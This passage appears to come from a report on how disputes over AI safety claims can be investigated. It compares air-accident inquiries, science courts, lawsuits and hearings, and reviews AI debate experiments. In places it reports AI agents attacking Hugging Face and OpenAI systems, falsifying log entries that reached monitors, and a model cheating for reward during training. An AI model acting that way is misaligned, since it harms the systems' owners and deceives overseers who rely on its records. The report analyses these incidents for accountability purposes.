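| Scope | The NTSB decides | OpenAI set the period and agreed the questions |
| Evidence | The NTSB can demand documents and testimony by subpoena | Investigators could ask |
| The company's role | It supplies technical staff, who work under the NTSB's direction, and it can propose findings | It supplied data and interviews, commented on drafts and could redact them |
| What the public sees | The report and a docket of factual reports, records and interviews | The report, with the extracts that OpenAI allowed |

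The third row describes what the NTSB calls its party system. The NTSB lets the manufacturer, the airline and others take part because they know the aircraft best, but it excludes their lawyers and insurers. The parties help establish the facts, and NTSB staff do the analysis. Because the parties often have opposing interests, an engine maker has a reason to notice when an aircraft maker's account is wrong. A similar inquiry into the July attack would have included staff from Hugging Face and the maker of the compromised OpenAI system alongside OpenAI's.

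In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off, and Boeing became a party to the NTSB's investigation. That June, Boeing gave reporters information from the investigation without permission. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to investigative material and said it would subpoena any records it still needed. METR and Redwood had no comparable way to discipline OpenAI, so they depended on its goodwill, which was considerable in this case.

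A subpoena can't recover evidence that nobody made or kept. After the same accident, Boeing could not find any record of the factory work in which its staff had removed the panel, and the cockpit voice recording was lost because the recorder kept only the last two hours. AI developers therefore need rules about which logs to keep and for how long, no matter who investigates an incident.

Air accident investigators have also had to work with recorders that the people under investigation may have switched off. Both recorders on SilkAir Flight 185, which crashed in Indonesia in 1997, stopped before the final dive. American investigators thought the radar data, the wreckage and the other evidence best fitted a deliberate act by a pilot, but the Indonesian committee in charge concluded that it could not determine the cause.

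Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, makes preventing accidents, rather than assigning blame or liability, the sole purpose of an investigation. American law also bars lawyers from using the NTSB's report in a suit for damages, though they can use its investigators' factual findings. These rules are meant to encourage people to be more open by making their words less likely to be used against them. Investigators still examine companies' conduct. The NTSB attributed the loss of the Boeing panel to the company's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. OpenAI's terms went much further than excluding blame, because they removed the company's decisions from the inquiry altogether.

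Parts of the aviation approach would be hard to copy. The NTSB has specialists in every part of an aircraft, but few people outside the AI companies know how to investigate a thousand agents. The agents' transcripts also contain working methods for breaking into computers, while an air accident docket contains little that would help an attacker. But the NTSB can't repeat a crash, whereas AI investigators can, at least in principle, run the same model again hundreds of times and change one condition at a time.

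### Wide inquiries and fast ones

METR had proposed something closer to this in late July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, developers would log all incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them closely. They would ask which models were involved, what the agents were trying to do, whether they deceived anyone and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. They would then trace the behaviour to its causes in training and check whether the developer's remedies addressed those causes.

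This would require far more access than OpenAI gave. Investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. Ideally, they could also remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears (an ablation).

The agreement with OpenAI, signed within days of the proposal, left out three of METR's questions: whether the incident was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have gone further, and how the behaviour arose in training and might be fixed. Answers to these questions would help most in predicting the next incident. OpenAI addressed the last one in its own report. It found that cheating increased during training runs that contributed to the research model, and that the model had sometimes earned rewards for it. But no outsider has seen the data behind these findings.

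The date range was also too narrow. It left out the message boards that agents had been using since May, and the days after 13 July when agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI started the range on 26 June because an agent first gained administrator access to the internal system that day, and ended it on 13 July because that was the day of the last significant attack on Hugging Face. The investigators could not check the reason for the start date, and the end date kept them from establishing whether agents had tampered with the message board before OpenAI copied it.

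A further worry is that concern about future access influenced the report. The investigators wrote that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgements in drafting and editing. They stand by their findings, and their admission lets readers take that pressure into account. An agency with a legal right to the evidence would face much less of it.

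There is still a good case for the narrower investigation. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one can establish basic facts sooner. METR's appeared about six weeks after the attack ended, while OpenAI was still investigating and its staff could still answer questions from memory. It gave the public an account of the agents' reasoning that didn't come from OpenAI. If METR had insisted on its full list, OpenAI might have refused, and nobody could have made it agree.

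The investigators' access also grew as the work went on. After the first visit, they were willing to publish with the data they had, as long as they described its limits, but OpenAI invited them back twice. If they had stopped after the second visit, they would have missed most of the transcripts and the falsification in them, and their report would have been seriously incomplete. OpenAI chose to extend their access, though nothing in the agreement required it to.

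Developers could commit to that extension in advance. A company might agree to a short inquiry, published within six weeks, and then a longer one whose questions the investigators choose. It would preserve the models and logs until both are finished. Evaluators who already work inside a company, as METR's staff began to do at Anthropic in October, could start without first negotiating access, a delay during which logs can be overwritten. For the July attack, a second inquiry could begin by examining the decision of 27 June and the logs that OpenAI's monitors saw, and by rerunning the research model under controlled conditions, since OpenAI had locked the model away rather than deleted it.

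## Taking a disputed claim to a hearing or a court

In the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI limited what the investigators could ask, and nobody could make it hand over more information. If a developer and its critics still disagree after a review like that, they can take the dispute to a panel of scientists or a court. The panel would understand the evidence but probably couldn't force the developer to produce it. A court can order the developer to produce evidence, but the legal question it decides is seldom whether a model is safe.

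### Kantrowitz's science court

In the journal *Science* in 1967, Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, proposed a hearing before scientists. He was concerned with "mixed decisions", such as whether to build nuclear reactors, which depend partly on unsettled science and partly on political or moral choices. Governments usually got scientific advice from committees. According to Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, Kantrowitz distrusted these committees because their members often had preconceived ideas and did not answer to the public. He wanted to separate the scientific questions from the political ones, have different people serve as advocates and judges, and publish the results. In 1975 he added cross-examination to the proposal.

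Kantrowitz called his idea the Institution for Scientific Judgment, but in 1976 a journalist called it a "science court" and the name stuck. Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, recalls that the name caused trouble because it reminded people of the authorities who had ruled against Galileo. Mazur, a sociologist, had made a similar proposal himself before he heard of Kantrowitz's. Both men served on a task force that President Gerald Ford's administration set up, and they drafted most of its report, which *Science* published in 1976. The procedure was roughly this:

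1. The organisers choose a policy dispute and pick out the factual questions in it.
2. They invite groups to apply to argue each side, much as a government agency chooses contractors.
3. Each side submits statements of fact, and the judges remove any that express a preference about policy.
4. Each side says which of its opponent's statements it accepts.
5. The two sides argue about the remaining statements in public and cross-examine each other. The judges are scientists from neighbouring fields, because experts in the field itself would probably have taken a side already.
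6. The court publishes the agreed statements, the judges' opinions on the disputed ones, and the questions that nobody knows enough to answer.

The judges would not recommend a policy. Martin (1977) points out in *Proposed "Science Court"* that their findings would hold only until new evidence arose.

Anthropic's claim that the risk from automated R&D was very low shows how this could work for AI. Anthropic and METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, so this statement would go straight into the published list. They would have to argue whether progress could still speed up dramatically without full automation. The judges would remove a statement that the remaining risk was acceptable, because it is a value judgement.

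### The power line in Minnesota

In September 1976 about 250 scientists, lawyers, officials and reporters met in Leesburg, Virginia, to discuss the proposal. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, its best-known critic, ended up endorsing an experiment to test it. By January 1977 the leaders of the main American scientific societies had endorsed one too. But Jimmy Carter then replaced Ford as president, and his administration had other priorities, so the national experiment never took place.

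The best chance to try a science court on a real case came in Minnesota, where two electricity companies wanted to build a 172-mile high-voltage line. They planned to run it diagonally across farmers' fields because federal agencies had refused to let it follow the interstate highways and state agencies had ruled out wildlife areas. In March 1977 Governor Rudy Perpich proposed a science court to examine whether the line endangered health and safety. The Ford Foundation and the National Science Foundation were willing to pay for it.

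The companies wanted the court to consider only health and safety. The farmers also wanted it to consider whether anyone needed the line, where else it could go and whether the state should be able to take land for it, and they wanted the governor to be the judge. Perpich rejected these changes in spring 1978 and the court never met, according to *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects*, a Physics Today news report that also covers the science court.

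Barry Casper, a physicist, and Paul Wellstone, a political scientist, interviewed the protesting farmers and concluded that they mainly objected to losing land without their consent for a social need they doubted was real. Casper and Wellstone thought the farmers had concentrated on health partly because procedures such as environmental impact statements gave them a way to raise it. One of the governor's staff disagreed, saying that health and safety were by far the main issues people had voiced.

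Kantrowitz replied that a broader forum was possible as long as the science court handled only its factual side. But this would not have satisfied the farmers, who could have accepted every finding about health and still opposed the line. Similarly, if critics object that an AI company is taking risks on everyone's behalf without asking, even a well-run hearing about test scores won't settle the dispute.

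### Separating facts from values

Casper objected more generally that choosing the important questions already involves political judgement. Mazur replied that separating questions of fact from questions of policy had never caused a serious problem in practice. For example, people could discuss whether chemicals leaking at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State, had made residents ill without discussing what the government should do for them.

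Mazur is right that people can usually write a factual question that both sides accept. But his trials don't resolve Casper's doubt that the choice of questions could be neutral. In Minnesota, the two sides disagreed about which questions to ask. Letting each side add factual questions would partly remedy this. For instance, the farmers doubted that the line was needed, which was partly a factual question about future demand for electricity.

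Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022) is an interview with a political theorist who wants to revive science courts. Pamuk gives killer robots as an example of research that society might want to limit. Kantrowitz's judges could consider how often such a weapon would hit the wrong target, but not whether anyone should build it.

### Does advocacy exaggerate disagreement?

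The few small trials suggest that advocates will look for the truth, though other critics argued that they would try to win instead. In one trial, Mazur acted as a go-between for scientists who disagreed about the health effects of power lines in New York State. They had testified in the same regulatory hearings but had never discussed their disagreements directly. Two scientists who thought the lines were dangerous gave him a list of factual claims. Their opponents called the claims vague and untestable, so the two rewrote them, and the opponents found the new list much better. Mazur stopped there because he was satisfied that the scientists could isolate the factual issues.

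Kantrowitz ran similar hearings at universities about Love Canal and missile defence. Mazur reports that in all these trials, opponents found they disagreed about fewer facts than anyone had thought.

US energy officials also tried an adversarial procedure in 1977, to compare eleven designs for fusion reactors. Scientists and engineers defended each design, usually one they had helped to develop, and critics looked for weaknesses. A panel then scored the physics, the technology and how desirable the reactor would be. Physics Today reports that some critics didn't take the job seriously, but that some changed their minds about a design when its advocates produced convincing evidence.

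This is encouraging, but most of these people were scientists at a university or at the agency that funded them. Advocates for a company preparing to sell shares might behave more like lawyers.

Critics also feared that people would treat the judges' findings as final and ignore the qualifications. Mazur eventually decided that the court didn't need judges. In his trials, the claims still in dispute were always ones that existing knowledge couldn't resolve, usually because there were no suitable data, and judges could only have confirmed this. He would have kept a referee to help the two sides write down what they agreed and disagreed about.

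Mazur's reasoning only partly applies to AI. Nobody, including a panel of judges, can yet determine whether a model that behaves well in tests is hiding an objective. But for other disputed claims, the developer often has the data needed to settle them. OpenAI, for example, should have the logs that would show whether its agents' falsified entries reached its monitors. Without access to those logs, judges would wrongly conclude that the question can't be answered.

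### Who would agree to take part

In every trial that Mazur describes, the side losing the policy fight was eager to take part. The winning side needed persuading, because it had little to gain from a hearing and might lose its advantage.

AI developers can usually release their models without winning an argument first, so they are likely to be reluctant to take part in a hearing. Kantrowitz thought that the fusion exercise had gone ahead because the energy department had the power to insist on it, and that the governor of Minnesota lacked that power. A government could insist on a hearing when deciding whether to buy an AI system. Sometimes the threat of a hearing is enough to produce agreement. In 1977 the medical editor John Bailar proposed a science court on routine X-ray screening for breast cancer, and he reported that the possibility of one led the medical societies to agree on guidelines.

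### What a court can compel

In an American civil case, the person suing files a complaint, and the defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss it. If the judge refuses, the case can move to discovery, where each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The judge can decide the case before trial if the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts.

Sworn questioning can produce evidence that no evaluator could have obtained. Elon Musk sued OpenAI, which he co-founded, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. In October 2025 his lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo to the company's independent directors before they briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. The memo accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Sutskever also said that most of the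 screenshots supporting it came from one colleague, Mira Murati. His testimony therefore told outsiders about a serious accusation and gave them a reason to treat it with caution, since much of the evidence came from a single source.

This evidence came out because it was relevant to Musk's claims. In 2026 the judge told the parties that the case was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". The legal questions included whether OpenAI had broken commitments about its mission and whether Musk had sued in time. A court can dismiss a late claim without looking at any safety tests, so a verdict for either side would have been poor evidence of whether OpenAI's models were safe.

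### Why claimants often don't get the evidence

People who sue over an AI system often need evidence that only the defendant has. Cen, Ismael and Zheng write in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that the person suing has to show why the evidence is necessary, but often can't do so without seeing it.

Two courts disagreed about whether a defendant could see the source code of TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. In *Chubbs* (2015), a California court refused access because it considered the published descriptions and validation studies enough. In *Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court granted access, noting that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies and had a financial interest in the program. The defence could also point to a similar program, whose code revealed that it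 left out some weak genetic evidence. This flaw was not apparent from that program's documentation, and researchers later showed that it could overstate the likelihood of guilt.

The *Chubbs* court in effect accepted something like a system card in place of the record. The reasoning in *Pickett* is better, because a description of a method can't show whether the programmers implemented it correctly. But the defence in *Pickett* got access partly because someone had already examined a similar program's code, and the first person to challenge a new kind of system won't have an earlier examination to point to.

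Defendants can also argue that the software didn't make the decision. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), the government described Chinook, a tool its visa officers used, as a way of displaying applicants' information. The court treated it as an organisational tool and did not order the release of the officers' working notes. The government had been deleting the tool's spreadsheets every day, so nobody could have produced those anyway.

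UnitedHealth, an American insurer, similarly argued that its program only guided physicians. Critics say the program led the company to refuse care to elderly patients. The patients' families could still sue for breach of contract, because the company's policies promised that physicians would make the decisions. The court therefore has to determine who made them, which it could do without establishing how accurate the program is.

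Even with access, examining the evidence can take a lot of work. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. OpenAI provided two virtual machines on which lawyers for the *Times* and other newspapers in the case could search its training data. After the *Times* had spent more than 150 hours on this, some of the results were deleted, and each side blamed the other. The newspapers then asked OpenAI to admit or deny a set of facts, which OpenAI counted as nearly 500 million separate requests and called unreasonable. The parties later agreed to search by web address and by six-word sequences, which would miss a paraphrase or an article copied to another site in fragments.

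Cen and colleagues write that many such disputes end before trial, but they don't give a rate, and a handful of selected cases isn't enough to estimate one. Only about one in a hundred civil cases in the US federal courts reaches trial. That figure covers every kind of dispute, and many of those cases end for reasons unrelated to secret evidence, so it doesn't show how often good claims about AI fail because evidence is secret.

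### A test for access

Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test that judges could use.

1. The judge asks whether the person suing could prove the claim without more access, or couldn't prove it even with everything the defendant has. In either case, the request fails.
2. The judge compares the benefit of the requested access with its risk. The benefit is what it would cost the person suing to obtain equivalent access alone. The risk is the defendant's expected financial loss from granting the access. The ratio of benefit to risk must be at least as high as the ratio for the minimum access needed to reproduce the basis of the claim.
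3. The defendant can propose a safer alternative, provided that it would serve the same purpose and its ratio is no worse.

Suppose a customer sues the developer of Model X, arguing that the developer's tests don't support its safety claim. The second step might look like this, using invented numbers.

| Access | Benefit | Risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum: transcripts of the 59 attempts | $3 million | $1 million | 3 |
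| Supervised tests on the developer's machines | $40 million | $5 million | 8 |
| A copy of the model's weights | $1 billion | $500 million | 2 |

The customer could run the supervised tests but could not have the weights. This seems sensible, but the judge would have to get most of the numbers from the developer, which has a reason to exaggerate the risk. The legal test also counts only the defendant's losses. If a leaked document could help someone make a weapon, most of the harm would fall on other people, so a judge would have to consider that harm separately.

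### Protective orders and settlements

Evidence that a court makes a company hand over may never become public. A judge can issue a protective order, which limits who may read the evidence and what they may do with it. The most sensitive material may go only to the other side's lawyers and independent experts. By December 2025 OpenAI had lost its attempt to withhold about 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations in the newspapers' case, but the court ordered it to give them to the plaintiffs' side, not to the public. A protective order is a form of controlled access, and a judge can punish anyone who breaks its terms.

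A settlement usually ends a case without any finding. In January 2026, Google and the chatbot maker Character.AI agreed to settle lawsuits by families who blamed the chatbots for harm to their children, including suicides. No jury in those cases will decide whether the chatbots were unsafe.

A settlement can also make evidence public if the plaintiff insists on it. When Minnesota settled its case against the tobacco companies in 1998, it required them to open their internal documents to the public, and researchers have since used tens of millions of pages. Because a state represents the public, it is better placed to insist on this than a bereaved family, which may need the money and have no use for the documents.

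### Who may testify as an expert

A judge also decides which experts a jury can hear. Under the old *Frye* rule, American courts asked whether scientists in the field generally accepted the expert's method. In its 1993 *Daubert* decision, the Supreme Court told federal judges to assess the method's reliability themselves. They can consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is, what standards control its use and whether scientists accept it. Since December 2023, the federal rule has explicitly required the side calling an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets its criteria.

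Many AI evaluations would be hard to defend on these questions. For example, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended mostly on how METR counted cheating. Nobody knows how often testers fail to find a model's best performance, so a claim that a model can't do something has no known error rate. A judge could reasonably exclude some of this evidence, and the person suing, who normally has to prove the case, may be unable to do so without an expert. Immature testing methods therefore tend to protect developers in court, even though they also prevent developers from showing that their models are safe.

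Jurs argues that *Daubert* moved the job of assessing science from scientists to judges, who are less qualified to do it. He proposed a federal Court of Scientific Jurisdiction to hear the most complex technical cases, but Congress has not created one. Judges can already appoint neutral experts. In 1996, federal judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists to examine claims that silicone breast implants caused disease. Two years later, they reported that they had found no good evidence of a link. Such a panel comes close to a science court, and the judge has the power to obtain evidence for it.

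### Suing for the government's records

A lawsuit can also be about the evidence itself. One filed in 2026 seeks the US government's criteria for testing frontier models. Without them, outsiders can't tell what passing the government's tests means or what result would make a model fail.

The Freedom of Information Act, the usual law for getting federal records, lets anyone request a record and sue if the agency refuses. The agency then has to justify what it withholds, usually by listing the documents and the legal exemption for each, and the judge can read the documents in private to check. This is stricter than California's SB 53, which lets a developer redact its own documents without anyone confirming the reasons.

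The Act covers only records that federal agencies hold, and it exempts classified information and confidential business information. An agency could probably withhold a company's test results as confidential business information. That exemption would be harder to apply to criteria the government had written itself, although the agency might argue that publishing them would endanger national security or help developers train models to pass the tests.

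### Hearings before legislators

Legislators can ask whether a company is acting safely even if it has broken no law. In the US Congress, committees can subpoena documents and testimony, but an individual member usually can't. Anthropic could therefore decline when Greg Casar asked for the logs of its three cybersecurity incidents.

Members of House committees usually have five minutes each to question a witness, which is rarely long enough to follow up a technical answer. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies testified under oath before a House subcommittee that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive. The hearing put those answers on the public record, but leaks and lawsuits brought out the internal papers in which company staff had called nicotine addictive decades earlier.

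A committee would do better to get the documents before it questions the witnesses. It could also ask narrow questions that a company would find hard to evade, such as who at OpenAI decided not to stop the ExploitGym test on 27 June.

### Choosing a forum

| Forum | Power to compel | Who judges | What the public sees | Speed | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science court, as proposed | None of its own | Scientists from neighbouring fields | The arguments and findings | Unknown | Which disputed statements of fact are correct |
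| Mazur's version without judges | None | Nobody | Lists of agreed and disputed facts | Fast if both sides cooperate | What the two sides actually disagree about |
| Civil lawsuit | Documents and sworn testimony | A judge or jury, rarely with technical training | The trial and many court filings, but little of the other evidence | Often years | Whether the defendant broke a legal duty |
| Suit for public records | Government records only | A judge | Whatever the judge orders the agency to release | Months or years | Whether the agency may keep the records secret |
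| Legislative hearing | Subpoena, if the committee uses it | Legislators | Usually the testimony, and any documents that the committee publishes | Days to months | Whatever the members ask, often without a formal finding |

A legislature could combine several of these methods. For Anthropic's three incidents, a committee could subpoena the logs and show them to two experts bound to secrecy, one chosen by Anthropic and one by its critics. The experts would publish a list of the facts they agreed on, such as how often a model had acted outside its restricted environment, and a list of those they disputed. The committee could then use its public hearing to examine the disputed facts. If either expert reported that a log was missing, the committee could question under oath the staff responsible for keeping it.

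## Deciding when the judges know less than the parties

The people who decide a dispute over an AI claim usually know less about the subject than the people arguing, whether the dispute goes to a court, a committee or the newspapers. The people best able to judge the claim often work for the company that made it, and outsiders with no stake in it often can't follow the evidence. Even METR lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons.

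In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to expose a lie. Researchers have since tested this on well over a thousand people, and the results are relevant to any judge who has to rely on experts.

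### One adviser or two

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues asked judges hard questions about science fiction stories the judges had not read. Each question came with one right answer and one wrong one. In some sessions, two people who had read the story argued for opposite answers. In others, the judge heard only one adviser, who had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. Advisers could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debating team, took turns as judges and advisers.

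Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates, but in only 74% of 96 sessions with a single adviser. In an average debate, they saw only about 3.5% of the story. The comparison was not fully controlled, because the researchers added the single-adviser sessions about four months after they began collecting debates.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question with AI models as the advisers. Its 21 human judges were right 88% of the time with two opposed advisers, 78% with one and 60% with none. In a separate test with AI judges, more persuasive opposed advisers led to more correct verdicts, while more persuasive single advisers led to fewer.

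Later experiments used real-world topics instead of stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges with strong views about COVID-19, half in line with mainstream science and half sceptical of it. The judges assessed factual claims about the disease after hearing from AI advisers that could cite scientific sources. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) divided 507 people among several procedures and asked them about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. They chose the participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

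| Experiment | Subject | Right with one adviser | Right with two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Stories the judge had not read | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Stories the judge had not read | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Claims about COVID-19 | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Unfamiliar science and technology | 48.8% | 57.6% |

The advantage is nine or ten percentage points every time, which is good evidence that an opponent helps human judges under these conditions. The result from Carro and colleagues is the weakest of the four. Its accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The people who heard two advisers also started lower, at 41.3% against 51.3%, so some of their improvement may have been a drift towards 50%.

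All four experiments made the single adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. Developers' claims may be true much more often than that, and a judge could then do well by believing them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias*. They told 192 people that an AI model was right most of the time, and gave each of them four questions, three of which the model had answered correctly. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This half were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants would have scored 75% by believing the model every time.

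The arguments for both answers made people less inclined to follow the model in general, which helped on the questions it had got wrong and hurt on those it had got right. If 95% of a developer's claims were true, a judge who believed all of them would score higher overall than the judges in any of these debates. But that judge would also accept every false claim, and believing a false claim of safety can do far more harm than doubting a true one.

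Debate is less reliable when the judge is another AI model. Carro and colleagues found that it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall might be due to chance. According to Carro and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that when the debaters have no information that the judge lacks, debate helps only if they are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers also disagree about the effects of training models on such verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate made models less likely to exploit flaws in the grading, but another team found that this exploitation grew worse even as accuracy improved.

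### Why an opponent helps, and when it doesn't

Suppose an adviser quotes a line in which a ship's captain agrees to a plan, but leaves out the next line, in which he changes his mind. A judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know to ask for the next line. An opposing adviser who has read the story can win by quoting that line, and the first adviser, expecting this, has less reason to leave it out. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, a single adviser defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the wrong verdicts with a single adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser.

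If an opponent who would gain by refuting a claim doesn't refute it, the claim is more likely to be true. Michael and colleagues think this may be why debaters relied less on quotations than single advisers did.

Some debates still ended in the wrong verdict. In 46% of these, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument, and in 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. These percentages are rough because there were only about two dozen wrong verdicts. Early stopping is easy to fix by requiring at least one reply from each side.

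The advantage also depends on evidence the judge can check. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, the debater with the wrong answer could invent an alternative story in which it was right. The judge would then have two consistent accounts and no way to choose between them.

Some flaws take too long to explain. One of the invalid proofs in First Proof contained an error that even a specialist could overlook, and a lay judge would have had little chance of following an argument about it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses lay checking using two rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Asking more questions helps much less if the judge can't understand the answers, because the second rate is then higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rates are 30% and 10%. A false claim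 then survives one check at most 40% of the time, and five independent checks at most about 1% of the time. If the subject is so difficult that people get the check wrong 60% of the time, those limits rise to 90% and about 59%.

The side that is wrong may also argue better. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people judge debates about detective stories whose culprit the researchers knew. In most debates, one side used a style meant to exploit a common bias, such as trusting technical language or longer arguments. Verdicts moved towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. The true effect may be smaller, because the researchers kept only debates in which the style had already swayed at least one AI judge.

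A developer that used an AI model to write its case could have an advantage over a critic without a comparable model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had each prepared for about eight hours. The AI moved people's views on policy 4.6 points further than the debaters did, though this doesn't show that the AI was wrong about anything.

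Khan and colleagues found that persuasiveness favoured the truth, but in their experiment both sides could have equally good advisers, and the quotations were genuine. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested a single AI adviser and found that true and false arguments were equally persuasive when people were unsure. People resisted a falsehood better if they were already confident of the truth. But confidence was a poor guide to who needed help, because 45% of the initial answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

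### From stories to AI risk

Some disputes about AI resemble the story experiments quite closely. For example, an opponent who had the responses to Anthropic's staff survey would have had good reason to point out that one of the 16 respondents never directly answered the question, and a judge could have understood this without knowing anything about AI.

The resemblance ends if only the developer has the record. The debaters in the story experiments had read the same text, while a critic of an AI company may have to argue from the passages the company chose to publish, without being able to quote the lines that follow them. Giving critics the right to speak at a hearing therefore helps much less if they don't also get access to the evidence, directly or through an expert bound to secrecy.

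Other disputes, such as whether a model that behaves well is hiding an objective or whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, have no text that contains the answer. The judges may also have strong opinions already. Rahman and colleagues found that people with mainstream views did 15.2 points better with two advisers than with one, but sceptics did only 4.7 points better, which could be chance. Most people probably have weaker views about AI risk than about COVID-19, but the experts a panel would want as judges often have strong ones.

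### An attempt to resolve the disagreement

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe it in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried a version of this on AI risk in April and May 2023. No test could decide the question directly, so the participants looked for nearer-term events that would change their minds.

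*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried group were specialists. Nine of the 11 sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Over eight weeks, both groups read, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours, while the median worried participant spent 31.

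| Median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

An existential catastrophe here means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover. The worried group's estimate fell, but argument doesn't explain all of the drop. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

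The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates and would usually be known by 2030. For example, a worried participant who puts the risk at 25% might give some event a 20% chance. If it happened, she would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it didn't, she would raise it to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 25%, because she should already have adjusted her estimate for any change she expected. Rosenberg and colleagues use these numbers to illustrate roughly how informative the better questions were.

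One of the best shared cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, leaving about 95% of the disagreement in place. The groups also cared about different evidence. The worried group's best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power.

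Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so their disagreement didn't come simply from misunderstanding. They also agreed about much of the future. Both thought it very likely that AI would exceed people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the worried group put the chance of extinction or some other severe harm from AI at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

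The two groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

Such a disagreement can survive shared evidence. Suppose one person puts the probability of a catastrophe at 25% and another puts it at 0.1%, and both accept that a new finding is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The first person's odds rise from 1:3 to 10:3, or about 77%. The second person's rise from 1:999 to 10:999, or about 1%. Both have responded correctly to the finding, but the gap between them has grown from about 25 percentage points to about 76.

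Rosenberg and colleagues later published a peer-reviewed account of the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The project had only 22 participants, whom the institute chose because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how most experts would respond. It is still a useful warning for anyone who hopes that a longer hearing will produce agreement. The working paper *Why They Disagree* separates arguments about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises, which suggests a more modest aim. A panel could check many of the factual premises and report how far the remaining disagreement depends on the others.

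### What juries do with conflicting experts

Psychologists have studied a similar problem by giving volunteers a summary or re-enactment of a trial and asking for a verdict. In *Individual versus group decision making*, mock jurors heard from two experts, one of whom relied on a much better study. The jurors were more sensitive to the difference in quality when cross-examination exposed the weaker study's flaws, partly because the cross-examination made their discussion more productive. Some earlier experiments found that cross-examination didn't help, but their jurors decided without discussion.

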